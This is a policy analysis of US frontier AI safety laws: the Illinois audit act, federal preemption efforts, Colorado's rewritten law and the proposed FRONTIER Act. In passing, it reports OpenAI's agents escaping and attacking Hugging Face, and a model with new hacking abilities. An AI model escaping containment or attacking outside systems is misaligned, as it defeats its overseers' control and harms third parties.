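The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows the California and New York laws. It has the same training compute and $500 million revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, and the law protects employees who manage those risks from retaliation, as in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin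 a year later.

### How the audit works

The developer chooses its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest" or expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. It also allows a developer to keep the same auditor indefinitely.

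The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on company premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. The act does not specify whether the auditor may run tests on the models themselves.

The auditor then decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on safety frameworks. That section also contains the duties Illinois took from California on transparency reports, internal risks and misleading statements. The audit does not cover the whistleblower rules or the duty to report incidents to the state, because they are in other sections.

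Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for cyberattack ability before release, but tests only two of the three models it releases in a year. The auditor compares the framework with the test records and reports a material deviation, with an explanation and advice on avoiding another. But if the developer tests all three models and its framework sets a very high threshold for danger, the auditor may have nothing to report even if one of the models is alarming. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this gap in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), saying that a company could do everything its framework lists and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world".

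Vague promises are another problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a breach of that promise, because the company keeps it whether or not it consults anyone.

The auditor's signed report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It must describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, on the same grounds that apply to its framework. The act gives officials no express right to the full report, though the attorney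 general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

### What follows from a bad finding

A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The developer does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations, delay a release or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the audit report would help identify possible breaches, but the state would still have to prove them in court.

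As in New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit counts as a violation. Even $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. If auditing raised the chance of paying the full first penalty from one in ten to one in two, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $500,000.

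Publishing the reports may therefore matter more than the fines. Customers, investors, journalists and prosecutors in other states will be able to read them. If a developer uses one framework for all three states, a breach reported in Illinois could also be evidence against it in California and New York.

From 2027, large developers must also register with the state on much the same terms as in New York, but they must renew every year.

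The act bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. The clause mentions only these models, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a ban on local AI regulation in general. An earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would also have stopped cities with home-rule powers from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. Legislators removed that restriction, so the act leaves Chicago free to write such a rule.

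Illinois, like California and New York, lets federal rules take the place of its own if they are about as strict, but it alone among the three also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

When a Senate committee discussed the bill on 13 May, the Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). An amendment filed six days later contained the current rules on competence and conflicts of interest. These rules probably exclude unqualified people, but auditors still have a reason to please their clients.

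Bullock (2026) predicts in *Congress Should Do Something* a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause AI companies the least trouble. A strict auditor may lose the next year's contract to a lenient one, and with so few large frontier developers, it may struggle to find another client. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, and Bullock thinks the main deterrent to hiring one would be the possibility of a lawsuit after something went wrong.

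Clear standards would make lenient audits easier to detect. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting, but no comparable standards exist for frontier AI, and Illinois has no explicit power to write them. New York's new AI office can write rules but has no audits to regulate.

People have disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the Illinois law, an auditor chosen and paid by OpenAI would have to decide which reading of the framework was right, with no agreed method for doing so.

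Financial auditing has had the same problem, because American public companies also pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to set auditing standards, inspect the auditors of public companies and punish bad work. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their audits, so the Illinois arrangement could work, but Illinois has no equivalent of the board.

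Accounting history also partly supports the law's defenders. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, told auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The accountants' professional body did not formally adopt such standards until 1948. A legal duty can therefore push a profession to write standards that don't yet exist, although the commission had powers over auditors that Illinois has not given its agency.

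The NYU Stern Center makes a similar argument about AI. It expects the law to encourage an auditing profession to grow, and thinks the delay until 2028 gives everyone enough time to prepare. It also points out that the audit is modest. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety. The center suggests that the state agency could issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

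Bullock also calls the audit provisions well designed. He blames the weakness on states' limited capacity to supervise technical audits of companies based elsewhere, and would prefer a federal agency that licensed the auditors.

The defenders are right that a compliance audit is feasible. Even a friendly auditor who has to sign a public report should be an improvement on California's law, which has no routine check on compliance. But the audit will work best where a company's framework contains specific promises, and expecting an audit gives the company one more reason to avoid making them.

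### Why a stricter bill passed so easily

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the legislature finished work on it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans. The House passed it 110 to 0, the Daily Herald reported. California's SB 53, a weaker bill, had met more resistance.

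OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Until the audits begin in 2028, companies that comply with the California and New York laws will need to make only modest adjustments, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's own policy already provided for a yearly outside check of its procedures, so the audit requirement mainly makes that check legally binding and more public, and applies the same duty to Anthropic's rivals.

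The sponsor, Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, also accepted changes requested by Anthropic, Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. The changes moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, let developers protect confidential material during audits, and made clear that the act gives private citizens no new right to sue.

Company support was probably not the whole explanation, since SB 53 had passed comfortably while OpenAI lobbied against it. SB 315 also lacked the ban on releasing dangerous models that had caused so much trouble for SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. Its revenue threshold exempted almost every business in Illinois, and two large states had already accepted the rest of its terms. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the bill built on what legislators thought was politically achievable.

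### What the trade groups wanted

Opposition came mainly from trade associations, which focused on the audit. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the requirement impossible to meet because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. The group wanted legislators to remove the audit, or at least study whether it could work before requiring it. The testimony also objected to a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and rules on child safety, neither of which appears in the amendment filed a week earlier or in the final law.

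In a letter titled *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (CCIA, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Pritzker to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which it said had chosen to study independent verification before requiring it. The Consumer Technology Association wrote to Edly-Allen that Illinois should wait for results from states that already had AI laws (CTA, 2026).

Auditors are in short supply. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on complying with the law, warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. But a study alone would not have created customers for new auditing firms, and the law gives these firms about 18 months to prepare.

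Companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, still complained to Schweikert about the cost for firms with few or no lawyers. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, which is a better argument for raising the threshold later than for abandoning audits. He also objected that the audit broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework.

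### Two plans for a national standard

OpenAI supported that plan and accepted the audit as part of it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can later adopt. Lehane lists independent audits among the essential elements, along with published frameworks and incident reports. He also warns against "policy creep" and says states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

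OpenAI had taken a different position in Illinois that spring, when it backed SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, and that it had no means of enforcing the safety plans it required. Lehane later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. SB 315 contains no such shield and preserves people's existing rights to sue.

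Anthropic wanted later laws to go further. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told the Daily Herald that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on the Illinois standard. In June the company had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

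Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reports. The Illinois audit can have a national effect without every state copying it, because a developer's framework covers its frontier models wherever people use them. People in Ohio can also learn from the audit whether the company kept its promises. A large developer can't avoid the law by moving staff out of Illinois, because it still has to register if it offers a frontier model there.

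OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore support the same bill while wanting different legislation to follow it. Anthropic has backed a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, according to Terms.Law (2026). Those evaluators would assess the risk itself, which the Illinois audit leaves to the company. If Massachusetts adopts the proposal, the state laws will no longer match, and developers will have to meet the stricter one.

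## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, and the Colorado case

While states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. Between May 2025 and March 2026 they proposed a ten-year ban in a budget bill, a clause in the annual defence bill and new legislation, and they also used an executive order. None of these has cancelled a state law, although federal pressure may have been part of the reason Colorado replaced its own.

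Congress can override state AI laws by statute, or authorize a federal agency to override them by regulation. The president cannot do it alone, so supporters of preemption went to Congress first.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained much of President Trump's programme. For ten years, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in Fortune (2025). The moratorium exempted laws that apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI. It included no federal safety rules, and Bullock later wrote that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

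Supporters chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in such bills that mainly concern something other than the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition on spending. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, states would have had to accept a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to qualify for extra broadband money. The money was to come from a new $500 million fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

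It was also much weaker, since a state could keep regulating if it gave up the money. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) quotes two critics who wrote that small rural states needed broadband funds, but richer ones such as California and New York could turn the money down and go on regulating. The condition would have restrained Republican states more than the Democratic ones that were writing the most ambitious AI laws.

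Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and did not want to endanger popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during overnight budget votes. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

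Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, so even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, since its supporters had already lost. The result still mattered, because under the House's text no state could have enforced a law like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 until 2035.

### The defence bill

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it, so they could have included a direct ban, but they would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. In November a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked from the White House. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suspected that the administration meant it as leverage to get preemption into the defence bill.

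If so, it failed. A bipartisan majority of state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders opposing the idea, and the House passed the defence bill without it on 10 December, according to The Spokesman-Review. Trump signed the executive order the next day.

### What an executive order can do

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold federal money from states that have them, and look for ways that existing federal law might override them. Like any executive order, it does not bind states, and nothing in its text cancels their laws.

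The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. One suggested argument is that such laws burden trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over that trade, and courts have long held that this also limits what states may do. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although most of the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. The Court held that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favour local businesses. Even *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, acknowledges that state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike.

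An older test lets courts strike down a law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To win on this test, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does little for safety. Bullock thinks judges will leave that judgement to legislatures. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, technology companies can now adapt their products to local rules, so a state law need not dictate how they operate everywhere.

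Private lawsuits against state laws have also had little success so far. A federal court refused a request by Elon Musk's xAI to suspend a California law on disclosing training data, PPC Land reported. In September 2026 another federal court refused xAI's request to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Both were early rulings, so xAI could still win either case.

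The funding threats may be more effective. Congress provided $42.45 billion for broadband in 2021, of which more than $21 billion was left for purposes other than building networks. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this remainder, as far as federal law allows. It also tells agencies to consider asking states that want other grants to promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money.

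The formula Congress set for distributing the broadband money does not mention AI laws. In a similar case in November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down an attempt to make transport grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement. A challenge over the broadband money would be harder, because the statute generally lets courts overturn funding decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock considers the outcome uncertain and points out that the fear of losing money for years during a lawsuit could deter even a state that would eventually win.

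Most of the plan depended on a list of onerous state laws that the Commerce Department had to publish by 11 March 2026. Without it, no state could lose broadband money under the order. The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) deadline to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models also depended on when the list was published. The list had still not appeared in May, according to Jenner & Block (2026). The agency in charge opened a small part of the $21 billion for more construction instead of explaining how states could spend the whole amount, according to *New BEAD* on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs.

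Even with the list, the FCC would have had a weak legal case, because its powers cover telecommunications services and AI is not one. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers. Bullock doubts that this argument would work against Colorado's law, which did not require false answers.

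The order did not stop the frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following May. New York and Illinois are large states run by Democrats, where a threat to withhold broadband money was likely to have the least influence.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft a national law for Congress to consider. The White House released its legislative recommendations in March 2026. CSIS describes them as a short document with seven parts, one of which would override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The aim was a light federal framework that would displace existing and future state laws.

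The order had ruled out recommending preemption of some state laws, including those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. The child safety exception was politically sensible because concerns about child safety had helped defeat the moratorium, but it did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding threats.

Recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them, and it had not done so by early December 2026. Some opponents of preemption still support a federal law. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Later proposals in Congress offered real federal duties in exchange for preemption.

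### Colorado's 2024 law

The executive order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, although that law did not deal with frontier models or catastrophes. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job, a home or a loan.

Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as a system unlawfully treating people differently, or its results unlawfully affecting them differently, because of characteristics such as race or sex. Companies that used the systems also generally had to have a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year.

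Colorado's law gave legal weight to a voluntary federal standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organizations identify, measure and manage the dangers of their AI systems. A company sued by the attorney general had a defence if it had found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and if it was following NIST's framework or another recognized standard about as strict.

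Suppose an employer with 500 staff used a program to rank job applicants, and the program unlawfully marked women down. If the employer discovered this in its own review, fixed the program and followed NIST's framework, it could defend itself. If the attorney general discovered the problem first, following the framework would not have been enough. Requiring companies to find and fix faults as well as follow the framework was sensible, because the framework describes a process and sets no acceptable level of bias, so a company could follow every step and still discriminate.

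### The rewriting of the law

Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had doubts about the law from the start. Both worried about a patchwork of state rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Polis supported broad federal preemption, although it would have taken power from his own state. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so in 2025 they postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

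On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The department claimed that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not rely on the argument about trade between states. Axios asked whether the case was part of the work the executive order had called for, but the department did not immediately respond (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

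Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause Colorado's law, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The state could not punish violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or within two weeks after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

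Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Programme and yearly assessments | Neither, but companies must keep records for three years |
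| People affected | Notice, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Protection for companies | Defence for those that corrected a violation and followed a recognized standard | 60 days to correct a violation before the state sues, where possible, until 2030 |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, CFO Dive reported, and the legislature's official summary mentions no defence based on NIST's framework. Companies still benefit from correcting mistakes within the 60-day period, but they no longer have to look for them first or follow any standard. Colorado replaced its original mixture of law and standards with a shorter list of direct legal duties.

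The federal government's influence on Colorado's decision is hard to measure. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* notes that legislators had been trying to revise the law for two years. They also faced a June start date that few of them wanted. But only five weeks after xAI sued, they removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department were challenging, so the lawsuit probably had some influence.

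In late 2026 the replacement was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives that date and shows that the office proposed detailed rules on 11 August. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says a revised draft in October kept the same date. The attorney general's office said it would focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted at least another year, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

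After Polis signed the replacement, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026).

### What a patchwork costs

The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot reasonably follow a different set of AI rules in every state. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states", Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said during the fight over the moratorium, according to Fortune. The executive order adds that start-ups suffer most and that some states are in effect regulating people outside their borders. States passed 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global.

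Some businesses do face this problem. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that they cover a very different set of companies from Colorado's. An employer that hires in both states has to work out whether it falls under one set of rules, both or neither. Much of this legal work costs the same whatever the size of the company. Legal fees of $200,000 would take 10% of annual revenue at a firm with revenue of $2 million, but 0.04% at one with $500 million.

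Little evidence shows how large these costs are. The executive order gives no estimate. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no figures for what its rules would cost businesses, a fair criticism since the state is about to enforce them. But without such figures, nobody can say whether the savings from a single national rule would justify giving up the protections in state laws.

The number of laws also matters less than how much they differ. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to comply with one state's law. If nine other states copy that law and each adds $5,000 of paperwork, the total is $145,000. If all ten states write unrelated rules, it could approach $1 million. The frontier safety laws are closer to the cheaper case, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's terms. Their heaviest duties also don't apply to smaller companies. The patchwork argument is stronger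 against laws like Colorado's, which affect ordinary employers and landlords.

Many critics of preemption would accept a national standard. MultiState thinks one would be better than 50 different state experiments, but notes that the framework repeatedly mentioned in the executive order does not exist. The moratorium would have saved companies the cost of complying with different state rules by leaving almost no AI-specific rules in place.

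The argument for letting states keep passing AI laws is that Congress can learn from them. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice had become law. It thinks Congress could build on the modest ones. A federal law could also avoid a fault in California's SB 53, which defines a safety incident so narrowly that state officials did not think OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

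Legislators learned less from Colorado's first law because no company ever had to obey it. Its troubles showed how hard it is to write a broad law on AI discrimination that a state's own leaders will defend. But there is no evidence on whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination, or whether its legal defence would have led more companies to follow NIST's framework.

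## The FRONTIER Act and the bargain over a national standard

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown, and restricted its release. The model changed the federal debate that spring. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed warnings about AI and national security and had mainly tried to block state safety laws. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in what its officials said afterwards.

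In early June the president signed an executive order for federal agencies to review new frontier models before release. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so a company can decline one and still release its model.

On 12 June the government went much further and used an export-control directive to cut off access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Export controls usually govern which foreign buyers may receive sensitive technology, and federal law exempts most export-control decisions from public comment and ordinary court review. People who wanted a statute saw the directive as improvised licensing. Officials had decided whether people could use a model, but Congress had never settled how dangerous a model must be before the government may withdraw it, how long a ban may last or how the developer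 can challenge it.

### Two versions in seven weeks

Congress already had a proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published it on 4 June with four other House members. It covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards as well as frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

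The draft borrowed the main duties for frontier developers from the California, New York and Illinois laws and added licensed private verifiers. In return, it would have overridden many state laws for three years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system. Its budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

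On 23 July the same six members, three from each party, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said incidents like that week's escape of OpenAI's agents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

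The July bill gave most of the powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. A month earlier, the House Science Committee had advanced Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

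| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, register, and report risks from internal use |
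| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier |

A commentary titled *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier. The June draft used a revenue threshold of $500 million, as the state laws do, which would have missed a laboratory that spends billions before it sells much. The commentary says the new tiers close that loophole. They narrow it considerably, but a laboratory with no revenue would still have only the lightest duties, however much it spent.

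The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a better training method let a company build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

The bill would address two weaknesses in California's SB 53. One is that companies may write weak frameworks. Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. But the bill's own list would mostly require developers to explain how they handle each subject, so how strict the minimum is would depend on who is Under Secretary.

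The other weakness is the definition of an incident. Loss of control over a frontier model counts under the federal bill even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But a report comes after the escape. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, asked for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

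Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored its framework for 180 days could owe $180 million, compared with perhaps $1 million in California. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue as well. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and a small federal settlement might then end the matter.

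### Licensed verifiers

The idea of licensed verifiers goes back to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called it "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government chooses an outcome and licenses private regulators that can deliver it. Companies must buy one regulator's services, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. Supporters hope private firms can hire experts and update their tests faster than a government agency can. Trahan's office made the same argument for the June draft.

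Under H.R. 9925, an independent verification organization would apply for a licence with a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary would grant the licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. Each very large developer would hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

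Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers' estimates could easily differ tenfold, given how ambiguous the companies' own tests have been. Weighing benefits against expected harm also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, and the benefits go largely to the company and its customers,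 while the harm could fall on anyone.

After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. The bill punishes a developer that blocks access or misses these steps, but not one that simply declines the advice. The Under Secretary's rules might add a penalty for that, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which would have had real authority over the companies that hired them, a verifier under this bill would mostly give advice, with a public record of whether the company took it.

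Companies would pay their verifiers, as they will pay their auditors in Illinois. The bill relies on licensing to keep verifiers strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer ignored its advice.

Lawsuits would do very little to deter carelessness by verifiers, leaving that task mainly to one official. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and someone who lost only property couldn't sue the verifier. Immunity may be necessary to attract any applicants, because no small firm could insure against a trillion-dollar claim.

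Nobody yet has a settled method for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its risk evaluations and audits rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The criticism applies at least as strongly to H.R. 9925. The sponsors allowed for a slow start, since the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. But an Under Secretary who found no applicant good enough, or did not want to license one, could postpone the duty indefinitely.

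### Emergency orders

If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also act without a referral.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh findings. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

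These limits address the complaint about the Fable directive fairly directly. According to the summary, federal officials also could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try export controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

The trigger is less clear than the procedure. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of enough deaths or damage. Read literally, the definition could cover a model long before any harm was close. A court would probably read "imminent" as adding a further requirement, but developers wouldn't know how strict it was until a case was decided.

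### What the states would give up

In exchange for these duties, the sponsors offered companies relief from state law. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but preserved those that apply when a company deploys a model or afterwards. Two California laws show how hard it is to separate the two kinds.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used in training. Because the summaries describe how a company made its model, the law seems to regulate development. But the duty arises when the company offers the model to the public, and the draft expressly preserved laws on offering AI systems. Trahan's office nevertheless listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would override. Overriding it would have freed xAI from a law it had failed to persuade a court to suspend.

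SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, sound and video their AI generates. The watermark is added only when someone uses the model, so this looks like a rule on deployment, but engineers have to build the marking tool beforehand. Trahan's office classed the law as partly overridden and did not specify which parts would survive.

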